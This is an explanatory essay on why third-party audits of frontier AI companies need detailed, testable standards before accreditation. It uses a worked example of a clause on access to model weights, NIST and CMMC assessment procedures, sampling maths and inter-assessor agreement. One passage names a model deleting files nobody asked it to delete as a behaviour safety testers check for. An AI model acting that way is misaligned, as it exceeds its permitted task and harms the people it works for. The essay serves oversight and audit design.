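# Why third-party AI safety assessment needs detailed standards, and which standards exist

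## The parts of a third-party assessment

In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both an organisation and its customers examines that organisation or something it makes. Accountants examine company accounts this way, and laboratories examine toys and electrical goods. A young industry now does the same for artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them. People who could not carry out the examination themselves rely on its verdict, so the assessor, the person or firm doing the examining, must decide before starting what counts as safe or secure. The criteria usually come from a standard, a published document of requirements against which the assessor compares the findings.

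The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the world's technical standards. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's common vocabulary, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to find how far it meets specified requirements. A note to the definition puts the requirements first, so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information. Requirements can be detailed or general, and ISO/IEC expect an inspector who faces a general one to use professional judgement, which leaves much of the verdict to the inspector. For example, "the casing must be safe to touch" and "no more than half a milliampere may leak to the casing" are both requirements, but only the second lets a manufacturer predict the verdict.

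This is urgent in AI because SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies' own minimum standards for technical safety controls are due a month later, so an auditor may start work before those standards exist.

### Who does what

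Electrical equipment in American workplaces is a good example because different bodies fill most of the roles. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, requires employers to use approved products in 39 categories, many of them electrical. OSHA does not write the product tests. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, organisations such as the American National Standards Institute publish many of the test standards, which contain the technical requirements a product has to meet.

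OSHA also leaves the testing to private laboratories, which it recognises as fit for the work after reviewing their applications and usually visiting them. The general term for this step is accreditation, in which an authorised body formally recognises that an assessor is competent and impartial for a named task. A laboratory may certify products only to the test standards for which OSHA has recognised it, and only from the sites OSHA has recognised.

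The manufacturer is the organisation under assessment. It asks one or more laboratories for a price and a timetable, then chooses one. Employers and the workers who use the equipment are the main people who rely on the result. Employers can take the laboratory's mark on a product as evidence that it complies. OSHA's inspectors also look for the mark when they inspect workplaces, and can penalise an employer whose equipment lacks the required approval. They cannot penalise the manufacturer, because OSHA has authority only over employers. Manufacturers still pay for certification because their customers cannot lawfully use such equipment without it.

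An assessor that depends on fees from the company it assesses has a reason to please that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for audits of AI companies, cites the energy company Enron as a warning. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. The consulting meant that Arthur Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design.

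One organization can also legitimately hold more than one of these roles. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on about 22 billion products a year, has both developed safety standards and tested products. An assessment needs a scheme, whoever writes it. ISO/IEC define a scheme as a set of rules that describes the things to be assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the method for assessing them, so a list of requirements with no method is only part of a scheme.

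### One assessment from start to end

A manufacturer that wants to sell an electric heater to workplaces first agrees on a scope with the laboratory, which specifies the model, voltage and factory. A certificate for the 120-volt heater doesn't cover the 240-volt version. When the assessor examines a whole organisation, the scope also has to cover sites, people and a period of time, and is much easier to get wrong. An AI developer runs many versions of its models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier system is outside the scope. Anyone who took that finding to apply to the whole company would be misled.

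Once the scope is fixed, the laboratory identifies which requirements apply and gathers evidence on each. To check the limit on leakage current, it follows a test procedure, which is a set of written steps for deciding whether a product meets a requirement. A technician connects a meter to each sample heater in a specified way, switches the heater on and reads the current. An assessor of a company also uses test results, but reads internal documents and system logs and interviews staff as well, partly to learn whether people do what the documents prescribe.

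ISO/IEC divide the verdict into a review and a decision. The assessor first reviews whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient, then decides whether it demonstrates that the heater fulfils the requirements. The assessor also needs a decision rule, which states the condition for a pass or a fail. For the heater, the rule could be that every sample must read half a milliampere or less. If the laboratory tests five heaters and one reads slightly over, the heater fails under that rule. Without a rule written in advance, the laboratory has to negotiate the result with its client.

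If the heater passes, the manufacturer can put the laboratory's mark on it. The mark is enough for a heater because the standard behind it is public and narrow. Readers of an AI audit need more. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor report the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning, how much confidence the audit supports, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and what the company should fix. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. In either industry, the statement is weaker than a guarantee. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal or contractual guarantee. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap," in which the public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, although the auditor has promised something more modest.

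If the heater fails, the manufacturer can repair the design and submit it again. Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to work similarly, with auditors and companies collaborating and companies able to fix problems before the results are published. This is sensible because the purpose is to get problems fixed, but a clean published report may not describe the system the auditor first saw. A reader who wants to know how the company performs when it isn't being audited would need the auditor to record the earlier failures too.

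A passing result can become outdated, so the laboratory must make follow-up inspections of production in case the factory has changed a part. The laboratory must also apply to OSHA every five years to renew its own recognition. An AI system changes faster than a heater. The developer can give a model a new tool, relax a filter or alter its instructions without changing the model itself, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to have a validity period and to expire early if its assumptions no longer hold, with fresh reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

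### Self-assessment, customer assessment and third-party assessment

Who performs an assessment affects how much weight its verdict deserves. A company that checks its own product performs a first-party assessment, or self-assessment. ISO/IEC use the same label when an outside consultant does the checking on the company's behalf and under its control. Under their definitions, anyone with a user's interest in the product performs a second-party assessment. This includes a customer checking a supplier, a consumer group, and a regulator acting to protect consumers. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product.

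Writers on AI do not always follow ISO/IEC's usage. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, uses "second-party audit" for work by contracted vendors, including consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte. Under ISO/IEC's terms, the same contractor would be a third party if it were independent and a first party if the client controlled its work. A company's promise to hire an "external auditor" therefore does not guarantee a third-party assessment. If the company chooses the tests, limits the access and can suppress the findings, the result is a self-assessment, even though an outside firm did the work.

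Self-assessment is acceptable in some settings. OSHA describes the CE mark on goods sold in Europe as a manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules, and does not accept it as a substitute for a recognised laboratory's mark. The European rules support the declaration by requiring manufacturers to keep technical documentation and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, they also require an accredited outside body to review the design and perform tests.

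The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly self-assessment can go. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By then the US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to the congressional investigation that Brundage and colleagues cite. The Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator had the expertise, but in internal surveys 39% of them perceived "undue pressure" from management.

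Lack of in-house expertise is another reason to use a third-party assessor. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes two roles for third-party firms, verifying AI systems independently and serving companies that cannot do the work themselves. The department counted over 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, its term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. Third-party specialists were a relatively small part of that market.

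### Certificates and attestation reports

Assessors hand over their verdicts in two main forms, which outsiders often confuse. In certification, the assessor states that the product or organisation meets a standard's requirements. In an attestation report, the organisation's management first makes a claim, usually with a description of the controls it operates, and an auditor then signs an opinion on that claim. SOC 2 reports, which many software companies give to business customers as evidence of their security, are of this kind. So are audited accounts, where the company prepares the figures and the auditor gives an opinion on them. (ISO/IEC use "attestation" more broadly, for any statement that something fulfils its requirements, so that certification becomes one type of attestation. Here the word has the accountants' narrower meaning.)

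In practice, certification and attestation differ in who decides what is checked. A company seeking a certificate has to meet requirements that someone else wrote. In an attestation report, management has considerable control over what it describes, so a customer who reads only the auditor's signature may miss what management left out. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest treating system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new system's properties and risks, as the counterpart of a company's financial statements. Developers decide what goes into those cards, so an opinion on a system card would have the same gaps as the card.

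### Checking a claim and judging against a standard

AI auditing in general has the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit includes verifying whether specific claims are true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model, and evaluating the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor can verify a claim perfectly and leave the public no safer. They give the example of a company whose only claim is that "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm this from the minutes of a meeting.

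This is why they want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well, including informal best practice. They also accept a company's own safety policy as one possible standard. A policy is better than a vague claim because it may contain commitments specific enough to check. But the company can rewrite its policy, and a modest policy is easier to comply with than an ambitious one. If auditors report only on compliance, the company with the modest policy looks better, so a fair comparison requires a standard that neither company controls.

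ISO/IEC reserve "verification" for confirming that a claim is truthful, typically a claim about past events or results already obtained. They use "validation" for claims about an intended future use, and it confirms only that the claim is plausible. An auditor can verify the claim "Our filter blocked 98% of the harmful requests in last month's test", but can at best find "Our filter will stop criminals from misusing the model" plausible, however good the evidence. Many of the claims people most want checked are about the future.

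### Safety and security

Audits of AI companies mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so the group keeps changing. Each system is built around its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's permission or knowledge.

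Security means protecting the system, its weights, and the surrounding data and infrastructure from theft, tampering and disruption. Safety means preventing serious harm from what the system does, whether it makes a dangerous mistake or does what a malicious user asks. Assessing them takes different skills. A security assessor might review who can reach the servers that hold the weights, then hire people to try to break in. A safety assessor might test whether the model will help a user plan a cyberattack, or whether it deletes files nobody asked it to delete.

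The safety and security parts of an assessment should be commissioned and read together because each depends on the other. Many of the safeguards that keep a model from helping criminals are separate from its weights, such as input and output filters and monitoring of user accounts, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Brundage and colleagues describe a company with a well-engineered public service and poorly protected weight storage. An auditor who looked only at the service would seriously underestimate the risk. Such a theft is plausible, since thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Conversely, even perfect security would not stop a paying customer from misusing the model through the public service, or prevent the model from causing harm while working for the developer's own staff.

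In both halves, a good result is also usually weaker evidence than in a heater test, where a low meter reading is good evidence that little current leaks. When a hired team fails to break into a company's network, the company learns only that this team did not get in with the budget and time it had. Brundage and colleagues caution that a state-backed attacker might still succeed. Similarly, when a safety tester fails to get a dangerous answer out of a model, someone else might still get one. If the standard does not state how skilled the testers must be and how long they must try, a company can improve its result by hiring weaker testers.

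## What makes a requirement testable

A requirement is testable if two competent assessors who look at the same facts have to reach the same verdict. Many requirements in real standards are not testable. A security standard for AI companies could easily include an untestable requirement such as "Appropriate controls shall restrict access to model weights." This gives an assessor very little to check, though few people would object to it.

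### Two assessors, one company

Suppose an AI developer has 900 employees, and 300 of them have accounts that can read the weights of its best model. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an actual standard for protecting weights.) Each of the 300 logs in with a password and a physical security key, and a manager approved each account when its holder joined. According to the login records, 180 of them have opened the weights in the past six months. Of the 120 who haven't, 15 moved to unrelated teams more than a year ago. The head of security last reviewed the list of accounts fourteen months ago. Another 20 people, all IT staff, can access a backup copy of the weights, but none of them has opened it this year.

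Assessor A passes the company. Assessor A considers access restricted because two-thirds of the staff have none, and accepts security keys as a strong control. Every account also has an approval on file. Assessor A thinks it is appropriate for researchers to keep access they might need next month, and doesn't look at the backup because they took "model weights" to mean only the copy in use.

Assessor B fails the company. A thief could take over any of the 120 idle accounts, which bring the company no benefit. Nobody noticed for over a year that 15 people had changed jobs, so Assessor B doubts that anyone controls the list. Assessor B also counts the backup, because a thief could use that copy just as well.

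The two assessors agree on every fact and differ only on what "appropriate", "restrict" and "model weights" mean, so neither has made a mistake. A company that understands this will hire Assessor A, whose interpretation is more favorable to it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. According to NIST's answers to frequent questions about the third revision (2024), the earlier requirements were written at a high level of abstraction, so assessors had "different expectations and interpretations" of whether an organisation met them. NIST added detail in the third revision, although some organisations had liked the vagueness.

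In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three US security standards, for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. They went line by line, looking for places where an organisation could follow the text exactly and still be insecure. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years of security experience, reviewed the tax standard separately. They agreed closely, and the four findings they could not settle all came from ambiguous passages. They were judging the standard and not a company, but an assessor would have to interpret the same passages to reach a verdict.

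### Rewriting the clause

A complete requirement has eight parts, and the original clause has only vague versions of three of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the original clause |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which things the requirement covers | "Model weights", undefined |
| Responsible party | Who must act | Missing |
| Action | What that person must do | "Restrict access" |
| Parameter or threshold | How much is enough | "Appropriate" |
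| Frequency | How often, or how soon after an event | Missing |
| Evidence | Which records the assessor relies on | Missing |
| Test procedure | Which steps the assessor follows | Missing |
| Decision rule | Which results count as a pass | Missing |

If a requirement's **object** is vague, the company can leave out inconvenient parts. Stevens and colleagues found that the payment card standard protected only the part of a network that holds card data, so an organisation with no security anywhere else could pass. An attacker could then break into an unprotected part of the network and reach the card data from there. The tax standard limited access to people with a "need to know" but overlooked computer systems that read the same data. The weights clause should therefore cover every stored copy, including backups and unreleased models, and every account, whether a person or a program uses it.

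**Responsible party.** In the original clause, "controls" restrict access and no person has to do anything. The managers of the 15 people who changed teams could each have assumed that the security department would remove their access, while the security department waited for the managers to ask. The tax standard also requires a review of access policy every three years without naming a reviewer. Stevens and colleagues blame the passive voice for this omission and point out that a recruiter with no security training would qualify. The new clause names the head of security as the person responsible.

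**Action.** "Restrict" could mean asking for a password, encrypting the files or letting fewer people open them. Assessor A focused mainly on how people log in, and Assessor B on how many people can log in. "Remove read access" is narrower, and an assessor can check whether someone has done it.

The **parameter** is the number or defined condition that replaces a word like "appropriate". The tax standard also requires a review after any "significant change" but doesn't define the term, so a reviewer who wants to avoid the work can call every change insignificant. For the weights, the new clause requires removing an account's access after 90 days without use. One could argue for 30 days or 180, but the assessors don't need to decide, because the standard already sets the limit.

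**Frequency.** The weights clause doesn't say when the company must review its list. The company last did so fourteen months ago and could truthfully tell an assessor that it plans to review it again. Stevens and colleagues found ten problems of this type in the payment card standard, where a control required an action but set no time for it. They recommend either a fixed interval or a triggering event with a deadline. The weights clause needs both, because with only a monthly review, someone who was fired could keep access for up to a month.

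A requirement is easier to test if it specifies what evidence the assessor should use. If the company gives the assessor a spreadsheet of account holders, the assessor can check it thoroughly and still miss an account that someone forgot to enter or deliberately left out. It is better for the assessor to export the list directly from the system that stores the weights. The Pentagon's certification rule for its contractors, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), also excludes drafts, working papers and unapproved policies as evidence.

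**Test procedure.** The clause has to require assessors to compare every account with the login records. Otherwise, an assessor with access to those records might interview the head of security for an hour instead, which would not reveal the idle accounts.

**Decision rule.** Two assessors who both count 120 idle accounts out of 300 could still disagree about whether the company fails. The simplest rule is that one such account is a failure. A tolerance of 1% would be equally testable, and fairer to a company with thousands of accounts. The rule also has to fit the other numbers in the clause. If the head of security reviews the list every 30 days and removes accounts idle for 90, an account can be idle for almost 120 days without anyone violating the requirement. If the clause did not allow for this, the assessors would disagree about an account idle for 100 days.

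With all eight parts in place, the clause is much longer:

> Every 30 days, the head of security shall remove read access to the company's model weights from each account that has not read them for 90 days. This applies to every stored copy of the weights, including backups and unreleased models. The head of security shall also remove an account's access within one working day after its holder leaves or changes teams. The company shall keep its login, personnel and removal records for 12 months. The assessor shall export the current access list from each system that stores the weights and compare every account on it with the login and personnel records. The company fails if any account still has access after more than 120 days without use, or more than one working day after its holder left or changed teams.

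Both assessors will now find the same 140 accounts in breach, 120 on the main copy and 20 on the backup, and will have to fail the company. Assessor A may still think the company's arrangements are sensible, but can no longer pass it on those grounds.

The clause still has two problems. First, the 20 IT staff may have a good reason for access they never use, since somebody must be able to restore the backup in an emergency. An exception for them would need its own threshold, such as a maximum of five emergency accounts, or companies would use it for everyone. Second, the assessor depends on the company to identify every system that stores the weights. Stevens and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the tax standard's procedure for listing the devices on a network. It did not require anyone to compare the devices found with those that should have been there, so an intruder's machine could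 be listed as legitimate.

### How NIST splits a requirement

NIST publishes its requirements separately from the procedures for assessing them. SP 800-53A is its guide to assessing security and privacy controls in federal information systems. The guide's stated purpose is to verify that controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes (NIST, 2022). SP 800-171A is the equivalent guide for contractors. Its current edition, *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), derives its procedures from SP 800-53A.

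Both guides break a requirement into short "determination statements", each of which the assessor finds to be satisfied or not. For example, the 2018 edition of NIST SP 800-171A uses six statements for the requirement to limit system access to authorised users, processes acting for them, and authorised devices. Three concern whether the organisation has identified those users, processes and devices, and three concern whether the system keeps everything else out. Separate statements are useful because a company can have excellent access controls but no record of who should have access, which a single overall judgement might hide.

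The assessor can then *examine* documents, settings and records, *interview* the people who do the work, and *test* a safeguard by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. For the weights clause, an assessor could examine the access list, interview the head of security about the monthly review, and test the result by trying to open the weights from an account that has supposedly lost access. The methods catch different failures. For example, a company may have a written 90-day limit that its administrators have never heard of, and the assessor would probably learn this only by interviewing them.

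NIST has also written more detailed assessment cases based on SP 800-53A. They give at least one action step for each determination statement, specifying the method, what to apply it to, and how deep and broad the check should be.

The assessor records a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" for each statement. An assessor who cannot get enough information also records "other than satisfied", so a company gains nothing by withholding its records. Under the Pentagon's contractor rule, the assessor normally marks the whole requirement as not met if even one statement is not satisfied.

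Splitting a requirement does not remove its vague words. The 2018 guide has a requirement on "least privilege", the principle that people should have only the access their work requires. One of the requirement's four statements is that the organisation grants access to privileged accounts in accordance with the principle of least privilege. Assessors A and B could disagree over that statement just as they did before. Ross and Pillitteri's version is better. It requires the organisation to authorise access only when assigned tasks make it necessary, review privileges at a stated frequency and remove them as necessary. "Necessary" still requires judgement, but an assessor can check whether the reviews happened at the stated frequency.

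### Values left for an organisation to set

NIST leaves that frequency open as an organisation-defined parameter, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) compares to a "fill-in-the-blank" option. A federal agency can set the value for its contractors, and if no agency does, the contractor must. According to NIST, the value then becomes part of the requirement and assessors can assess it as such.

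Ross and Pillitteri's procedure on inactive accounts, which resembles the rewritten weights clause, shows how this works. The assessor first checks whether someone has defined how long an account can be inactive before the organisation disables it, and later checks whether the organisation actually disables accounts that have been inactive for that long. A contractor that never chose a period fails the first check, and one that chose 90 days but ignored it fails the later one. But a contractor that chose five years and kept to it would pass both.

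US agencies raised this problem while NIST was drafting the new edition. Friedman (2023), in *DOD, agencies raise concerns over tailored controls in proposed NIST CUI publication*, quoted one objection that the blanks made the document "neither a standard nor scalable", because each agency could write its own version into its contracts. In comments on a later draft, the Pentagon's chief information officer called fill-in-the-blank wording unnecessary and suggested that NIST could publish a range of acceptable values if it feared contractors would choose badly (DoD CIO, 2024). NIST kept the blanks. The Pentagon then set its own values for them in an April 2025 memorandum, although its contracts still required the previous edition (Crowell & Moring, *DoD Specifies Implementation Requirements for NIST 800-171 Cyber Standard*, 2025).

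A range seems the best of these options where companies differ. The Pentagon's contractor rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, does something like this for the word "periodically" by letting the contractor choose an interval of up to one year. If each AI company chose its own limit for idle accounts with no maximum, two assessors would agree about any one company, but a customer could not compare two companies that had both passed.

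### How many items to check

In the weights example, a computer can compare all 320 accounts with the login records in seconds. If the clause also required a written reason for each account, someone would have to read the reasons and decide whether they were genuine. That would take longer, so most assessors would read only a sample.

Suppose a share *f* of the items fails the requirement and the assessor draws *n* of them at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a good item. The probability that all *n* are good is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one failure is

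1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) uses the same formula, as FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) explains. If 15 of the 300 accounts on the main copy have no genuine reason behind them, *f* is 5%. An assessor who reads 25 reasons then has about a 72% chance of finding at least one bad account, and a 28% chance of seeing nothing wrong. (The formula is exact for a very large group. With only 300 accounts, the chance of finding one is slightly higher, about 74%.)

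| Share of items that fail | 10 checked | 25 checked | 60 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | more than 99% |

Sample size also affects whether assessors agree. If Assessors A and B each draw their own 25 accounts, and one bad account means failure, the chance that one passes the company and the other fails it is roughly 40%, even if the clause is perfectly worded and neither assessor makes an error. With 60 accounts each, the chance that they disagree falls below 10%.

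A standard that sets no sample size therefore leaves the strength of the test open, and a company that wants an easy assessment can look for an assessor who checks only ten items. In its 2018 guide, for example, NIST asks for a "representative" sample at the lower levels of coverage and a "sufficiently large" one at the highest, without giving a number for either. Financial auditors have similar freedom under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator for company audits. They use professional judgement to plan a sample, and its size depends on their objectives and the sample's design.

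A single sample size may not suit every company, since 25 accounts might be all of them at one firm and a tiny fraction at another. Standard writers could instead state the failure rate that the assessor must be able to detect and with what probability, and let the assessor calculate the sample size, *n*. For a large group, a 95% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate takes 59 items, and a 1% failure rate takes about 300. In either case, the assessor has to choose the items at random, because the calculation doesn't hold if the company picks them.

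### Meeting a requirement is not the same as being safe

A precise requirement can still be the wrong one. The tax standard that Stevens and colleagues studied required organisations to change their passwords regularly, which is easy to test. But the rule encourages people to write the new password down near their desks, so the researchers concluded that organisations might have been more secure without it. Another rule required a check on every third piece of electronic storage, to confirm that the organisation had properly destroyed the data on it. That is also easy to test, but it gives a small memory stick the same attention as a drive that holds thousands of times more data.

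Across the three standards, the researchers identified 148 security problems that could remain in an organisation that complied perfectly. Outside experts who worked with these standards reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, considered another ten plausible and rejected three. In a well-known case, auditors certified in September 2013 that the American retailer Target complied with the payment card standard, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. The breach shows that the certificate wasn't proof of safety, but it doesn't prove that the standard was useless, since Target might have fared worse without it.

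A certified organisation may also be safer than its certificate implies. Officials at New York City's cyber defence agency rejected two of the researchers' findings because the agency's practices already went beyond the tax standard. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) studies organisations that add their own security measures to fill gaps in the mandatory programmes. The certificate alone does not distinguish them from organisations that do only the minimum.

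Conformity means that an organisation meets the stated requirements, and effectiveness means that its safeguards achieve their purpose. The Pentagon's rule defines an assessment as covering both: the assessor must determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The outcome is the hardest of these to judge. For the weights clause, an assessor can show that the head of security removed idle accounts on time, but not that this made theft less likely. Staff could open the weights once every 90 days just to keep their access. A thief who tricks one of the 180 active researchers into giving up a login, and gets past the security key, can copy everything without the company breaching the clause.

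NIST notes that testing can include penetration testing, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses that no specification covers. The company could give such a team one ordinary researcher's account and ask them to copy the model weights. If they succeed, the company still conforms to the clause on idle accounts, but the people who wrote it should change it. Merely adding detail about idle accounts would not fix the problem, and might encourage the box-ticking that critics of detailed standards worry about.

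## Why accrediting assessors is not enough

Assessors A and B reached opposite verdicts on the same company, and accrediting assessors would not necessarily prevent this. A government could accept verdicts only from accredited firms, as OSHA does with its laboratories, which would keep out incompetent and corrupt assessors. But A and B could both know security well and have no stake in the result, so an accreditation body could approve them both.

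### What an accreditation body checks

ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for accreditation bodies' competence, consistent operation and impartiality (ISO, 2017). ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, an overview by a US accreditation body, lists testing, calibration, inspection and the certification of products, people and management systems among the activities these bodies accredit. Accreditation bodies also evaluate each other against 17011, as ANSI notes in *Overview of ISO/IEC 17011*.

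An accreditation body judges each assessor against the ISO/IEC standard for that type of work.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What has to come from another document |
|---|---|---|
| 17011 | Accreditation bodies | What each type of assessor must do |
| 17020 | Bodies that carry out inspections | The requirements that the inspected item must meet |
| 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs some part of its work | The management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security |
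| 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The limit that a test result must not exceed |
| 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | The product standard |

The four standards for assessors cover much the same ground. An assessor must employ competent people, guard against conflicts of interest, follow a consistent procedure, keep records and deal with complaints. A firm could do all of this perfectly and have no view on how many people should be able to read a model's weights. (ISO/IEC 42006, which adapts 17021-1 for firms that certify AI management systems, depends on a separate standard in the same way.)

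The Pentagon's contractor programme illustrates this division. The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* sets 20 requirements for the firms that assess contractors. A firm needs authorisation or accreditation and has 27 months from its authorisation to comply with ISO/IEC 17020. Its assessors undergo background investigations, and the government reviews the firm for foreign ownership or influence. Each team has at least two certified assessors, and a certified assessor from outside the team reviews its work. A contractor that disputes the result can appeal to the firm and then to the accreditation body.

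All of this is sensible, but it doesn't cover how a contractor should protect its data. For that, the assessor has to use NIST's requirements. Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, describes the purpose of 17011 in *ISO 17011* as the consistent application of assessments to existing standards and schemes. Accreditation can't serve that purpose unless such a standard already exists.

### The case for writing criteria first

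The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An assessor's verdict is useful to outsiders only if another competent assessor would reach it from the same facts.
2. Competent assessors will reliably reach the same verdict only if they share criteria.
3. Accreditation shows that assessors are competent and impartial, but doesn't supply the criteria.
4. Therefore, criteria have to exist before accredited assessors can give useful verdicts.

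One could object to premise 1 that some findings are valuable because nobody else would have made them. A gifted tester may find a way into a company's network that ten others missed. But the tester can then show the others the way in, and they will agree that it exists. An assessor who passes a company has nothing comparable to show, so a customer who learns that another competent assessor would have failed the company has little reason to rely on the pass.

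Premise 1 also makes agreement between assessors necessary but not sufficient, because two assessors can agree when both miss the same fault. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor built on the same model as the system it examines will probably miss the same faults that system would.

Doctors and financial auditors are the obvious counterexamples to premise 2, because they rely heavily on trained judgement and the public mostly accepts the results, but both professions also use shared standards. A doctor can see that a patient is seriously ill without a decision rule, but doctors also share diagnostic criteria, treatment guidelines and recommended doses. Accounting standards define what counts as revenue and when a company may record it, so two auditors who examine a sale start from the same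 definition. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (Heuchert and Hastings, 2026) cites two standards that address how auditors should use judgement to decide whether they have enough evidence: ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, and ISO/IEC 27007, a guide to auditing information security.

AI assessors have fewer rules to follow than doctors and get worse feedback, and both make it hard to train their judgement. A doctor often finds out whether the patient recovered. An assessor who wrongly approves a company's defences against theft of its model weights may not discover the mistake for years, either because nobody tried to steal the weights or because nobody noticed the theft.

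One objection to Premise 3 is that accreditation could bring in criteria indirectly. If one body trained all the assessors, they might learn to interpret "appropriate" in the same way. Something like this seems to have happened in aviation. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 experts about two certification standards, DO-178C for aircraft software and Common Criteria for the security of IT products. The aviation experts thought that evaluators in different countries were fairly consistent, and attributed this to annual meetings, continuous training, and policies and position papers on particular technologies.

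Under Common Criteria, private laboratories evaluate the products and an oversight body is supposed to keep them consistent, but the experts saw clear differences between American and European practice. One clause requires the evaluator to determine that a design is "an accurate and complete instantiation" of the security requirements, which leaves a lot to interpretation. One policymaker said that the scheme eventually had to specify exactly which test activities it required. These are experts' impressions rather than measurements, and aviation may also be easier to evaluate because evaluators can check some safety properties directly in the source code. Still, an accreditation body that teaches everyone the same interpretation has in effect written criteria, and it might as well publish them so that companies and their customers can read them.

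This conclusion holds even if the criteria are imperfect or incomplete. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. They have a good reason, since in a new field somebody has to find out which tests work. But if each audit firm defines its own criteria, a pass from one means something different from a pass from another. Until the criteria converge, it would be better to treat such audits as expert reports than as certificates.

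### How to measure agreement

Suppose Assessors A and B each judge the same 100 companies, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **A fails** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 65 companies, but they would have agreed on many of them by chance. If A passed 60% of companies at random and B independently passed 55% at random, both would pass 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% and both would fail 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. They would agree 51% of the time without looking at any evidence.

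A statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) removes this chance agreement. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.65 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.29.

Kappa is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. *Reliability and validity of multicentre surveillance of surgical site infections* uses a scale for medical raters on which 0.29 is "fair" agreement. That label seems generous for an assessment, since 35 of the 100 companies would have received a different verdict from the other assessor.

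Correcting for chance matters most when nearly everyone passes, as in many certification schemes. If A and B both pass 90 of 100 companies, A alone fails five, and B alone fails the other five, they agree 90% of the time. But kappa is slightly below zero, because they never agree on which company should fail. A scheme that reports only the percentage could therefore look very consistent while its assessors have no shared standard for failing a company.

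Small disagreements also add up across a long standard. If two assessors agree on each requirement 95% of the time and a standard has 20 requirements, they have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of agreeing on all of them. To raise that to 90%, they would have to agree on each requirement about 99.5% of the time. This assumes that disagreements on different requirements are independent. In practice, they probably cluster, because one assessor is stricter in general or one company keeps poor records, and this would raise the 36%, in the extreme case to 95%. Two assessors can also disagree about individual requirements and still reach the same overall verdict, for example if the company clearly fails another requirement.

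### How often real assessors agree

Many methods for assessing the security of AI systems rely on checklists and narrative justifications. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) argue in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* that different assessors may therefore interpret the same evidence differently. Their framework instead gives each control a specific record to inspect, such as a configuration file, and a written rubric for scoring it from 0 to 3.

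People can agree closely when they score written material. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports of AI evaluations. Their scores matched exactly on 85.4% of 390 judgements and were within one point on 96.2%. Scoring a report is easier than assessing a company, because both scorers read the same document and neither has to decide what to look for. Having two audit firms assess the same AI company would be a much better test of whether assessors agree.

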